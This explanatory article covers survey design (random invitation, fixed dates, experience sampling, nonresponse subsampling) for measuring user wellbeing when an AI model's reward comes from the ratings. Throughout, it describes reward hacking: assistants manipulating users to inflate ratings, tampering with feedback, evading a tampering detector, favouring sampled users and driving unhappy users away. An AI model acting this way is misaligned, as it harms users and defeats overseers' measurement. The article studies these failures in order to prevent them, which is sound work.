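AI researchers sometimes study incentives with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its actions to that variable and from there to its reward.

When an app shows a survey after long conversations, the assistant's behaviour affects the score by changing how long people talk and therefore who gets the survey. If the app invites people at random instead, who gets invited still affects the score, but nothing the assistant does can change who that is. The assistant's behaviour still affects who chooses to answer. It also still affects people's wellbeing and, through that, their ratings, which is the effect the developer wants.

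The bias formula leads to the same conclusion. A person's chance of appearing in the data is a × q, where a is their chance of being invited and q is their chance of answering once invited, so the bias is cov(a × q, y) / mean(a × q). If a is the same for everyone, it cancels out and leaves cov(q, y) / mean(q). If a varies, weighting each response by 1 / a leaves the same bias. In the running example, that bias is 0.71 points, as before.

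### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea during training in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They give the example of an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to do whatever raises the reported satisfaction. It might learn to make the user easier to satisfy, because its actions can influence the feedback used to judge them.

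In decoupled approval, the system samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. An action that tampers with ratings can still inflate them, but the higher rating goes to whichever action the system asked about.

Suppose an honest reply deserves a 6 and a manipulative reply deserves a 3, but sending the manipulative reply adds 10 to the next rating, whichever reply is being rated. If the supervisor rates the reply that the system sends, the honest reply gets 6 and the manipulative one gets 13, so training favours manipulation. If separate coin flips instead decide which reply the system sends and which one it asks the supervisor to rate, the system will have sent the manipulative reply half the time, whichever reply is rated. This adds 5 on average to both replies' ratings. The honest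 reply then averages 11 and the manipulative one 8, which preserves the 3-point difference they deserve.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, their method then updates the policy just as it would without tampering. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating the supervisor could give at that moment, so it doesn't favour any action over another.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where a system collects apples. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the system can push. With standard reinforcement learning, the system tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes and scored 1.0 on the actual task, compared with 14.8 for a system trained on feedback it could not alter. The researchers then switched to a simulated supervisor who judged each action by its long-term consequences, and had the system optimize only for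 immediate approval. Tampering fell to 18%. Adding decoupling reduced it to 6%, the same rate as when the system could not alter its feedback. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the feedback, and a smaller part came from decoupling. The figures are averages over two training runs.

The researchers also trained a detector to penalize tampering. The system learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes. This is a reason to prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper over monitoring for tampering, although Uesato and colleagues consider the two complementary.

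The guarantee fails if an action raises its own rating more than the ratings of other actions. A reply that puts a user in a good mood may raise all ratings equally, but a reply that convinces the user that good advice sounds like flattery raises the ratings of flattery. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and think their assumption that there are none is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method could still work if the system rarely takes such actions, but they do not prove this.

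Decoupled approval also requires ratings of actions that the system never carried out. A supervisor can judge an unsent reply by reading it, but a user can't report how they would feel six weeks after receiving advice they never got. The method therefore can't make a wellbeing survey safe to use as a reward. Random invitation applies the same principle to the choice of whom to ask, which a survey can randomize.

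In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the other part of the method in MONA, where the system optimizes one step at a time and an overseer judges each step by its likely consequences. The overseer rates the step the system takes rather than a separate action.

### How the system can regain influence

A survey can include a random draw and still let the assistant affect who gets invited. This most often happens when the survey draws visits or conversations instead of people. If a developer surveys a random 1% of each day's users, someone who uses the assistant on n days in a month has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ probability of being selected, which is 1% for one day and 18% for 20 days. Duan and colleagues describe this bias towards frequent users in LinkedIn's surveys about specific actions, such as a job search. An assistant trained on such a survey could raise its score by getting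 satisfied people to come back more often. To reduce this bias, Google draws individual users, so that someone who visits once in the week and someone who visits daily have a similar chance of being invited.

Surveys triggered by an event also miss people who never trigger them. LinkedIn reduced the bias by selecting members only the first time they perform the action in a given month. This gives everyone who performs the action at least once an equal chance, but members who never perform it still have none, and most of the invitations go out early in the month. In the running example, suppose 30% of people doing well have a conversation long enough to trigger the survey, but only 15% of people doing badly do. Even if everyone who sees the survey answers it, the mean is 6.44 instead of 6.0. Triggers make sense for LinkedIn because only people who have searched for a job can judge the job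 search, but a wellbeing survey doesn't need one because everyone can rate their own wellbeing.

Eligibility rules can unexpectedly bias a random sample. LinkedIn found that a simple random draw from its active members, combined with a 90-day break between surveys, gradually favoured light users. Heavy users were eligible more often, so LinkedIn invited them sooner and then had to exclude them for 90 days. Correcting for this afterwards was nearly impossible, because nobody could predict how often each member would visit. Fixed random groups avoided the problem because each group had its turn regardless of how active its members had been.

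Excluding people whom a developer's software has flagged as being in crisis might be humane, but it is still risky. If the software flags a quarter of the people doing badly, removing them raises the mean of the frame from 6.0 to 6.21, and an assistant that steered distressed people into saying things that trigger the flag would raise it further. HCAHPS has a similar weakness, because it excludes patients discharged to nursing homes, and hospitals help decide where patients go. A developer that keeps such a rule should at least publish how many people it removes, just as hospitals must report their exclusions.

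A sampling frame that contains only active users leaves out lapsed users. LinkedIn had a similar problem when it compared an old mobile app with its replacement. It wanted to describe everyone who had used its app in the previous six months, but each survey ran inside the app for 30 days and was more likely to reach frequent users. The survey of the new app also missed anyone who hadn't switched. About 5% of users were still on the old app a year later, and they differed from the others in how much they used the app and how they rated it.

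Duan and colleagues tried to correct the results by weighting respondents to match all app users from those six months on job-seeking status and activity. This lowered the score by 6.5 points in the United States and 10.9 in Germany, on a scale from −100 to 100. Part of the correction was for nonresponse, since US members actively looking for work answered six times as often as the others and gave scores 22 points higher. These weights are less well justified than inverse invitation probabilities, which the developer knows because it set them. The weights assume that members with similar job-seeking status and activity would give similar answers whether or not they responded. The researchers say they don't know how much bias remained.

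Someone drawn fairly from a complete frame may still never see the invitation. Google shows its invitations inside the product, so a user who stays away during their assigned week misses theirs. Suppose that 90% of people doing well open an assistant during their week, but only 60% of people doing badly. The mean among those who see the invitation is then 6.29, although everyone had the same chance of being drawn. Müller and Sedley favor asking people while they are using the product, because the experience is fresh. That is a good reason when the question is about the product, but a much weaker one when it is about someone's life. Email or post can reach people who haven't opened the app.

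OpenAI's 2025 survey of emotional use chose one group at random but still had several of these problems. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the study with the MIT Media Lab, describes a survey of two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation. The control group was a random sample of voice users. The other group, called power users, consisted of people who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a particular day. For both groups, the survey was a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, although voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices. Someone who used ChatGPT only on a phone could therefore be in the sample without ever seeing the survey.

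In November 2024, 2,333 control users and 1,743 power users answered the survey. The researchers acknowledge that it was restricted to the website and warn of selection bias because answering was voluntary. They report the groups separately, which suits a study of how heavy users differ from others. If they had combined the groups without weights, power users would have supplied 43% of the answers. Training on the power users' answers would be especially risky, because the assistant's behaviour helps determine who sends the most messages.

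The assistant could also learn who is in the sample. Suppose the account data it can read include a field marking the 10,000 users due to receive a survey. If it treats those people better and raises their wellbeing by half a point, the score rises from 6.0 to 6.5, while the true mean for all users rises only to 6.005. The invitations would still be random, but the assistant's treatment of the people invited would no longer represent its treatment of everyone else. Williams and colleagues' model learned to use cues in simulated users' backgrounds to single out the 2% it could exploit, so an assistant could probably learn easily from a clearly marked field. It could also identify people in the sample from a survey banner in the text it sees, or through a memory feature if a user mentions the invitation.

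Keeping the list on a separate system helps, and so does waiting to make it. For example, the developer can freeze the frame on 1 March and draw the sample on 1 June, so that nobody knows during those three months who will be asked. Similarly, in HCAHPS, firms sample patients who have already left hospital, so staff can't give better care to those who will receive the questionnaire. If the survey has later waves, the protection lasts only until the first invitations go out, because participants then know they are in the sample and may tell the assistant.

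## Asking on fixed dates instead of at convenient moments

A random draw determines whom the developer asks, but not when. If the app chooses the time, it will tend to ask when a conversation ends, when a task has just gone well, or when the person next logs in. Meta's team found that thumbs-up ratings also clustered at the ends of conversations. Timing affects both the moods people report and who is there to report them, and a schedule set in advance prevents the app and the assistant from choosing the time.

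### One user over thirty days

Maria, a hypothetical user, has ten good days, ten ordinary days and ten bad days in a month. If asked every day, she would rate the good days 8, the ordinary days 6 and the bad days 4, for an average of 6.0. She opens the assistant more often when she feels well, and the app shows her a survey whenever a conversation ends with a finished task.

| Kind of day | Days | Rating | Days she opens the assistant | Days the survey appears |
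|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Bad | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Maria answers every time, and her ten ratings average (6 × 8 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 7.0, which is one point too high. About half of the error comes from the trigger, and the rest arises because she uses the assistant less on bad days. Asking her at every visit would still overstate her mood, because her average over the 21 days when she opens the assistant is 6.48.

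Suppose the developer emails Maria on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, whether or not she has used the assistant. The emails might reach her on one good day, two ordinary days and one bad day, which gives 6.0, or on two good days and two ordinary ones, which gives 7.0, no better than the triggered survey. If the dates have nothing to do with her moods, four ratings will typically miss her true average by almost 0.8 points. These errors are random, so they nearly cancel out over 10,000 users like her, while the triggered survey is still a point too high because it overstates every user's average by that much.

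Suppose a new version of the assistant is so brisk with upset people that Maria stops opening it on bad days, while her moods stay the same. The triggered survey no longer receives its only 4, so its average rises to 7.33. The ratings collected by email still average 6.0. Training on the triggered survey would therefore reward the brisk version.

### Dates counted from enrolment

Researchers can survey everyone on the same days after they join the study, for example days 7, 30, 90 and 180. As soon as someone enrols, a program logs all four dates, then emails each questionnaire on its date at the same local hour. People who ignored the day-7 questionnaire or have stopped using the product still get the day-30 one.

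Researchers have to count the days until a survey from a date that the assistant cannot change. If they counted from a person's last conversation, for instance, the assistant could delay the survey by drawing an unhappy user into one more chat.

This schedule works well for measuring lasting wellbeing, particularly if the questions cover a period such as the past two weeks instead of the present minute. Comparing answers from day 7 and day 180 can also show whether early comfort lasted. The schedule provides little information about how mood varies from hour to hour.

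The day of the week can distort such comparisons. Someone who enrols on a Monday gets the day-7 questionnaire on a Monday, the day-30 on a Wednesday, the day-90 on a Sunday and the day-180 on a Saturday. If people feel better at weekends, their wellbeing will seem to improve between day 30 and day 90. Spreading enrolment evenly over the week removes this effect, and spreading it over the year does the same for holidays.

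A more serious weakness is that an assistant could predict the dates. If it raised a user's mood by one point on day 30 alone, the day-30 score would rise by one point, but the user's average for the month would rise by only 0.03. The developer should therefore keep enrolment dates out of any data the assistant can read. The developer can also have the keeper of the random seed pick each person's date from a short range, such as days 27 to 33. The assistant would then have to raise the user's mood for the whole week to be sure of the same gain.

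*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much denser schedule. In this four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They filled in one questionnaire at the start and another at the end. Each day they received an email with a short survey and instructions for that day's conversation, and they rated their emotional state before and after talking to ChatGPT. Once a week they answered standard questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

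The daily ratings could detect a brief lift from a conversation, while the weekly scales could show whether people were growing lonelier. The starting values for dependence and problematic use came from the first weekly questionnaire, because people needed some experience with the chatbot to answer. Those values therefore include any effect of the first week.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study, although completion paid $100. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, sent very few messages, or took more than 72 hours to return the opening, weekly or final questionnaires. These rules make sense in an experiment on regular use, but in a wellbeing programme they would undo the protection of fixed dates, because an assistant that discouraged unhappy people from using it would also remove them from the results.

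In the running example, a loss of this size could raise the mean from 6.0 to 6.35. This would happen if 42% of people doing well and 25% of people doing badly lasted to the end, which would give an overall completion rate of 38.6%, as in the trial. The real difference between those who stayed and those who left could be larger or smaller.

### Random moments within fixed windows

In experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, psychologists who study daily life often signal people at unpredictable moments and ask how they feel right then. *Individual Differences Limit Predicting Well-being and Productivity Using Software Repositories* (2021) gives the usual names for the alternatives: people answer after set intervals in interval-contingent sampling, when a signal arrives in signal-contingent sampling, and when something happens in event-contingent sampling.

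In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026) used both surveys sent at random times and surveys triggered by activity. They followed 626 adults in Ireland, Germany, France and the Czech Republic for a week. A phone app sent one survey at a random moment in each of seven daily windows, such as 10:15 to 11:45. An activity tracker triggered further surveys after 20 minutes of sitting or 5 minutes of walking or running. People had 15 minutes to answer, with reminders after 5, 10 and 12 minutes.

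If an assistant cannot predict when the signal will come, it has little to gain from being charming at particular moments. To raise the average, it would have to improve people's moods for much of the day, by being useful or by flattering them. It can still affect who keeps answering, however. If the signals come from its own app, people who delete or mute the app drop out, so a text message or a separate app is safer.

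The method is good at measuring momentary mood, because people don't have to remember how they felt. Averaging the answers from enough signals also gives a fair picture of a typical week. The method is less suited to questions about life as a whole, because someone can be in a good mood for most of a week while their marriage is failing.

The usual failure is that people miss signals. Researchers call the share of signals that people answer "compliance", and a meta-analysis of 477 articles, cited by Bouchan and colleagues, found an average of 79%. Recent reviews of particular groups found similar rates. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* pooled 23 studies and found 78.6%, but estimated that compliance in a new study could be anywhere from 49% to 93%. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, which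 reviewed studies of adolescents and young adults, found 91% for once-a-day diaries and 77% for studies with several signals a day.

A developer should expect a lower response rate than these percentages, because they cover only people who agreed to take part. In addition, 13 of the 48 studies in the review of young people had dropped participants from their analyses, often for answering too little, which raises the average. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* found that 67% of young people invited from the general community enrolled. If 67% enrol and then answer 79% of signals, the study gets answers to 53% of the signals it would have sent if everyone it approached had enrolled. Enrolment among users of an app would probably be far lower.

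In Bouchan and colleagues' study, people answered 63% of surveys overall. The rate was 65% on weekdays and 60% at weekends, and it fell from 64% in the morning to 58% in the evening. An unweighted average would therefore give weekday mornings too much influence. Because the researchers know how many surveys they sent in each time window, they can weight the answers to correct for this. Weighting by time window does not help if people skip surveys because they feel low.

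People answered 66% of the surveys triggered by their own activity and 61% of the random ones. The higher response rate does not make the answers more representative, and the triggered surveys oversampled moments when people were sitting still or on the move. *Mobile-Based Experience Sampling for Behaviour Research* (2015) found that surveys triggered by different phone sensors gave different estimates of how much time people spent on each behaviour.

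There is also evidence that convenient moments can be harmless. *Machine Learning-based Context-Aware EMAs* (2025) reanalysed existing data to estimate the effect of having a model choose moments when people were likely to respond. The response rate would have risen from 82% to 93% in one group and from 87% to 94% in another. Positive-mood scores hardly differed, averaging 13.7 at the chosen moments and 13.4 at random ones in one comparison, and 16.9 and 17.1 in the other. But that model was designed to find moments when people would reply and was not rewarded for higher mood scores. Training an assistant on those scores would reward it for asking when people feel good.

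### A measure at every session

Psychotherapy services have long struggled to find out how their patients fare, because many patients stop coming before they get the final questionnaire. A service can instead give the questionnaire at every session and use each patient's last answers as the final score.

England tried this at two demonstration sites, in Doncaster and in Newham, east London, which opened in 2006. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) evaluated the first 13 months. Patients completed two short questionnaires at every session, one on depression and one on anxiety. They received a broader symptom questionnaire and an employment questionnaire only at the first assessment, at every sixth session and at the end of treatment. The table shows how many of the patients who had attended at least twice and finished with the service had a final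 score.

| Questionnaire | When asked | Doncaster (1,654 patients) | Newham (249 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and anxiety | Every session | 99.6% | 88.3% |
| Broader symptoms | Start, every sixth session, end | 6% | 56% |
| Employment | Start, every sixth session, end | 27% | 54% |

Doncaster's patients averaged 4.9 sessions, so many never reached a sixth. Therapists there treated patients mostly by telephone, reading out the questions and typing in the answers, which helps explain why so few scores were missing.

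Because the sites had depression and anxiety scores for almost everyone, Clark and colleagues could check how patients with missing forms had done. They used the scores collected at every session to compare patients who had completed the less frequent questionnaires at both the start and the end with patients who hadn't. In all but one of the comparisons, patients with complete forms had improved significantly more. Their improvement, measured in standard deviations, was on average 1.72 times as large, with ratios from 1.09 to 2.47. They had also attended more sessions, which suggests that many of the others had dropped out early.

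If patients with final forms improved by 1.72 units and those without by 1, a service that gets final forms from 27% of its patients, as Doncaster did for employment, would report an improvement of 1.72. The true average would be 0.27 × 1.72 + 0.73 × 1 = 1.19, so the service would overstate it by more than 40%. This calculation is rough because the ratio varied between sites and questionnaires.

England then made collecting scores at every session part of its national programme, now called NHS Talking Therapies. Clark, Canvin and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, report scores from before and after treatment for 98% of patients, up from 38% in a survey of services before the programme began. They counted the remaining 2% as not having improved, so a missing score could not make a service look better. But the programme's questionnaire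 about patients' experience of the service is not part of every session, and only about 10% of patients complete it, according to *Introducing our series on publicly available mental health data*, an overview by the health-records research project OpenSAFELY.

The 98% covers only people who attended at least twice. In Doncaster, 3,102 people had finished with the service, but 877 never attended and 571 came once, which leaves the 1,654 patients in the table, or 53% of the total. Nationally, NHS England counted 1.81 million referrals and 670,419 completed courses of treatment in 2024–25. Many people drop out for reasons unrelated to the quality of care, but a service that discouraged difficult patients at the first appointment would remove them from its outcome figures.

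The last score also tends to come from a good day. *Using routine outcome measures as clinical process tools* explains that session scores help therapists decide when a patient has improved enough to leave. Suppose Maria's therapy ended the first time she reported an 8. Her final score would be 8 even if her average had stayed at 6.0. Some of the programme's measured gain could therefore fade without anyone relapsing. This doesn't make its recoveries illusory, since real improvement also brings scores to the point of discharge.

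Clark and colleagues' follow-up fits this pattern, though real relapse would produce the same results. In early 2008 the two sites posted questionnaires to former patients and telephoned those who didn't reply. Of those who responded, 50% in Doncaster had recovered, compared with 56% at the end of treatment, and 42% in Newham, compared with 57%. Only 51% of the people contacted in Doncaster and 36% in Newham answered. The sites surveyed everyone in the same two months, so the time since a patient's last session ranged from 16 to 74 weeks. Surveying each patient a fixed time after enrolment or discharge would have reached people at comparable stages.

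Asking at every session protects less with an AI assistant than it does in therapy. Therapy sessions are scheduled, and Doncaster's staff telephoned patients who missed theirs, whereas users talk to an assistant when they feel like it. Asking Maria each day she opened the assistant would give a score of 6.48, and the brisk version would raise that to 7.06 by keeping her away on bad days. Frequent users would also count for more, as they do when a survey samples visits instead of people, unless the developer uses one score per person.

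Session scores are still useful alongside fixed dates, because they give the developer some information about people who later stop responding. In Doncaster, the people who answered the follow-up had ended treatment with lower depression scores than former patients as a whole, so the researchers could tell that the follow-up over-represented people who had done well. They found no such difference in Newham. A developer could make the same comparison at day 30, provided it keeps the session scores out of the reward.

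### Late answers, reminders and closing dates

A fixed date determines when the question goes out, but people can answer later. Suppose Maria ignores surveys on bad days. If her emailed question expires at midnight, she answers about two times in three, and her answers average 7.0. If it stays open for a week, she answers almost every time, because a better day soon comes along, and her answers still average 7.0. The longer window raises the response rate from 67% to nearly 100% without reducing the bias, and the developer no longer sees the unanswered surveys that would have been a warning.

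How long a question can stay open depends on the period it covers. Fifteen minutes makes sense for "How do you feel right now?", and Fang and colleagues' 72 hours suits a weekly scale. A question about the past month can stay open for two weeks if it names the month, although a person's present mood will still affect how they remember it. The survey system should record when each answer arrives. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Parental Well-Being and Time Use* notes that electronic surveys prevent the late entries that people can make in paper diaries. Answers that arrive after the deadline should be counted separately and left out of the main score.

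Reminders should also follow a fixed schedule, so that everyone who has not answered gets the same number of reminders, in the same words and after the same delays. If reminders are sent only when someone next opens the app, the fixed-date survey goes back to reaching only active users. The assistant should not deliver the reminders, because it could remind contented people more warmly.

Nobody should be able to move the closing date once the first invitation has gone out. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* found a few studies that extended data collection for a good reason, to ensure a minimum number of entries when participants had missed surveys. In a programme that trains or selects AI systems, the same flexibility would let a team choose its result. If 3,000 people have answered by the deadline with a mean of 6.60, and another week would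 bring 400 more answers with a mean of 7.50, waiting would raise the overall mean to 6.71. In an A/B test, a team could extend the deadline only for the version it prefers, and the extra 0.11 points could be enough to make that version win.

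## Pursuing a random subsample of people who do not answer

When the survey in the running example closes, 3,400 of the 10,000 people invited have answered. Their mean rating is 6.71, while the true mean is 6.0. Telephoning the other 6,600 would be expensive, and sending more invitations would only bring in more people like those who already answered. The developer can instead draw a few hundred of the nonresponders at random, make a serious effort to reach them, and use their answers to represent all 6,600.

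Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling, or double sampling. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed it in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in part in 2004) to combine postal questionnaires, which are cheap but easy to ignore, with much more expensive interviews that reach people who ignore their post.

### Drawing and weighting the subsample

On the closing date, the developer lists everyone who has not answered and draws a random fraction of the list, here one in ten, using the same procedure as the first draw. It then follows up with these 660 people as intensively as the budget allows, for example with a personal email, a letter and several phone calls at different times of day. It does not contact the other 5,940 again.

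Interviewers who could choose whom to pursue would probably start with people who seemed likely to pick up the phone, and those people may also be happier than the rest. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, by Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, describes a similar problem in business surveys. Small firms in effect opt in to answering, so it is debatable whether the respondents still form a probability sample. Following up only a random subsample of nonrespondents reduces the problem.

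The table shows the numbers to expect in the running example. The last row is for a pursuit that only partly succeeds.

| | Doing well | Doing badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Answer the invitation | 3,200 | 200 | 3,400 |
| Do not answer | 4,800 | 1,800 | 6,600 |
| Drawn for pursuit | 480 | 180 | 660 |
| Answer when pursued (70% and 40%) | 336 | 72 | 408 |

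Suppose for now that all 660 answer. Their mean is (480 × 7 + 180 × 2) / 660 = 5.64, and because the developer drew them at random, this is an unbiased estimate of the mean of all 6,600 nonresponders. The estimate for everyone combines the two means in proportion to the number of people each represents:

estimate = (n₁ × m₁ + n₂ × m₂) / n = (3,400 × 6.71 + 6,600 × 5.64) / 10,000 = 6.0.

Here n is the number of people invited, n₁ is the number who answered the invitation, m₁ is their mean, n₂ is the number who did not answer, and m₂ is the mean of those pursued. The calculation is the same as giving each pursued person a weight of 10. Without that weight, the mean of all 4,060 answers would be 6.53, because the pursued people would make up only 16% of the data but represent 66% of the people invited.

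The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = σ² / n + (k − 1) × W × σ₂² / n.

The first part is the variance if all n people had answered the invitation. The second is the variance added by pursuing only one nonresponder in k. W is the share of people who did not answer, and σ₂² is the variance of ratings among them. In the example σ₂² is 7.21, compared with 6.25 overall, because a larger share of nonresponders are doing badly. The formula gives 6.25 / 10,000 + 9 × 0.66 × 7.21 / 10,000 = 0.0049, so the standard error is 0.07. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the second part.

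With this precision, the 4,060 answers are equivalent to about 1,270 answers from a random sample. When the developer invited all one million users, the 340,000 volunteers' answers were equivalent to 13 such answers.

### How many people to pursue

Pursuing a larger fraction of nonresponders makes the estimate more precise, but so does inviting more people in the first place. The best balance depends on what each costs. Let c be the average cost of inviting someone and processing any reply, and let d be the cost of pursuing one nonresponder. Multiplying the variance by the total cost and finding the minimum gives

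best fraction = √[ (c / d) × σ₂² / (σ² − W × σ₂²) ].

In the running example, the part of the formula that depends on people's ratings is 7.21 / (6.25 − 4.76) = 4.83. If an emailed invitation costs 4 cents and a pursuit costs $20, the best fraction to pursue is √(0.002 × 4.83), or about one in ten. If a pursuit costs $2, the best fraction is nearly one in three. The developer can then scale the survey to the precision it needs. For example, inviting 40,000 people and pursuing 2,640 would halve the standard error.

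The developer has to guess W and σ₂² before the first survey, but for later surveys it can use earlier results. It can also round the calculated subsampling rate. A Census Bureau paper, *Optimum Nonresponse Subsampling Rate for the American Community Survey*, reports that a 1993 calculation for that survey gave a rate of 0.38, which the Bureau changed to one in three because it was simpler to carry out.

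The rule assumes that everyone pursued will answer. When many won't, it can be better to spend more on each of fewer people. Suppose the developer spreads the same $13,200 over 1,320 people at $10 each, and gets answers from 50% of those doing well and 20% of those doing badly. The estimate is then 6.47, compared with 6.32 if it spends $20 each on 660 people and gets answers from 70% and 40%. The larger group gives a smaller standard error, but its greater bias matters more.

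### When some people still do not answer

In the partly successful pursuit, 408 of the 660 people answer, with a mean of 6.12. Using their mean for all 6,600 nonresponders gives an estimate of 0.34 × 6.71 + 0.66 × 6.12 = 6.32. This removes a little over half of the original 0.71-point bias. The rest remains because people doing badly are again less likely to answer.

The estimate also depends on which respondents represent the 252 people who never answered. In the calculation above, only the people who answered after being pursued represent them. Suppose the developer instead gives each pursued answer a weight of 10 and every other answer a weight of 1, then divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights. All the respondents then represent the missing people, including the 3,400 who answered straight away, and the estimate is 6.39. The first method is better here because people who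 never answered are probably more like those who answered only when pursued than those who answered straight away. The developer should choose a method before seeing the ratings.

Neither method reveals how the missing people feel. Worst-case bounds show how much they could matter. To calculate them, the developer gives everyone it never reached the lowest possible rating, then the highest. Before any pursuit, 34% of the people invited have answered, with a mean of 6.71, so the bounds are

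0.34 × 6.71 + 0.66 × 0 = 2.28 and 0.34 × 6.71 + 0.66 × 10 = 8.88.

After the partly successful pursuit, the 252 people who never answered represent 25.2% of those invited. The people reached contribute 0.34 × 6.71 + 0.408 × 6.12 = 4.78, so the bounds are 4.78 and 4.78 + 2.52 = 7.30. Sampling error can widen the bounds by up to 0.2 points at either end.

The width of this range is the length of the scale multiplied by the share of people missing. A range half a point wide would require answers that represent 95% of the people invited, which few surveys achieve. When a quarter of people are missing, bounds can't show that a new version of an assistant has raised wellbeing by half a point. Assumptions can narrow the range. If the developer assumes that the missing people average between 2 and 7, for example, it becomes 5.28 to 6.54. Anyone who finds that assumption too strong can use the wider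 range.

The lower bound is also hard for an assistant to exploit, because losing an answer can never raise it. If the assistant silenced the 10% of people doing badly who still answer the invitation, the volunteers' mean would rise from 6.71 to 7.00, but their lower bound would fall from 2.28 to 2.24. The bound would still make a poor training reward, because it counts missing ratings as zeros and so would reward the assistant for pestering people to answer. It is more useful published beside the score, where a widening range would show readers that fewer people are answering.

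### How official surveys do it

The American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to describe the country's people and housing, samples about 298,000 addresses a month. According to the Bureau's *American Community Survey Multiyear Accuracy of the Data*, households first receive a letter asking them to answer online, then a paper questionnaire about two weeks later if they haven't. In the third month, the Bureau draws a random subsample of the addresses that still haven't answered and assigns it to interviewers, who telephone or visit.

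The U.S. Census Bureau pursues a larger fraction of nonresponders in neighbourhoods where it expects fewer households to answer without an interviewer. *Supporting Statement B*, a document the Bureau filed with the federal budget office, lists a rate of one in two where it expects at most 35% of households to answer this way, two in five where it expects up to 50%, and one in three elsewhere. In remote Alaska and some Native American areas, interviewers pursue every address. An AI developer could also pursue more of the nonresponders in groups that rarely answer, such as new users, as long as it weights each pursued nonresponder's answer by the inverse of the fraction pursued in that group.

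In 2024, about 63% of households responded without being pursued, and about 58% of those pursued gave an interview. The final response rate was 81%, with each pursued household counted at its full weight. Pursuit used to work better. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates that in 2019 about 80% of pursued households responded and the final rate was 91%. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Potential of the American Community Survey* (2015) cites a completion rate above 95%, though that rate may be defined differently.

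Since 2020, the Bureau has also lacked the resources to pursue as many households as it planned, so it caps the number each month and lowers most of the fractions in proportion. This doesn't bias the results, because the draw is still random, but each interview represents more households and the estimates become noisier. A budget cut would have the same effect on a wellbeing survey. Dropping the most expensive cases would be worse, because people who are hard to reach would have no chance of being counted.

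Even with this effort, the respondents differ from the people sampled. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Guidance for Comparing the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates* (2025) compares them using tax returns and other government records, which also cover many nonresponders. In 2024, 41.95% of responding households included a married person, compared with 38.12% of the full sample. That gap had grown from 3.44 percentage points in 2023 to 3.83. Respondents were also richer and more often over 60. These figures describe the data before the Bureau's weighting adjustments, which may reduce the differences.

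The General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, pursued a random subsample of nonrespondents in its 2004 round (Smith, 2006, *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*). After about ten weeks, interviewers had completed 2,162 interviews, and 2,171 cases remained open. The survey kept a random half of the open cases and dropped the rest. Interviewers then spent about ten more weeks on the cases it kept and on people who had made appointments or started an interview. The survey ended with 2,812 interviews and a response rate of 70.4%.

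That response rate counts each interview from the subsample twice. In general, if c₁ people answer at first, the survey pursues one nonresponder in k, and c₂ of those pursued answer, the rate is (c₁ + k × c₂) / n, where n is the number of eligible people in the original sample. It estimates the share of eligible people who would have answered if the survey had pursued every nonresponder. In the running example, it is (3,400 + 10 × 408) / 10,000, or about 75%.

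The people interviewed after the subsampling were more likely than those interviewed before it to live in large cities, work full time, have a college degree and have a high income. The two groups did not differ significantly in gender, race, marital status or number of children, so a check on only these last four characteristics would have suggested that the people who answered early were representative.

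The subsample excluded another 144 people already classed as final nonrespondents. A wellbeing survey will have a similar group, because a developer should leave people alone once they have clearly refused. But these people remain on the frame, so the developer should count them as missing when calculating worst-case bounds.

### Incentives and changes of mode

Smith also describes the National Survey of Family Growth, a US survey about pregnancy and birth, which spent eleven months on the full sample and one month on the subsample. For the subsample, it used its most productive interviewers, let other people answer the initial screening questions more often, and adjusted the type and amount of its incentives. About 40% of the people pursued responded, which raised the overall response rate from 64% to between 78% and 79%. The new approach attracted older people, whereas the first had attracted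 more teenagers.

All these changes came at once, so the survey can't show how much the incentives contributed. A large payment also doesn't guarantee that people will respond. Most participants in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment never finished it, despite the $100 for doing so. A developer could measure the effect of incentives in its own survey by offering a payment to a random half of the pursued people. It should compare the ratings as well as the response rates, because a payment that mainly persuades satisfied people to answer would raise both the response rate and the bias. The payment must not depend on the answer, and the assistant should have no part in offering it.

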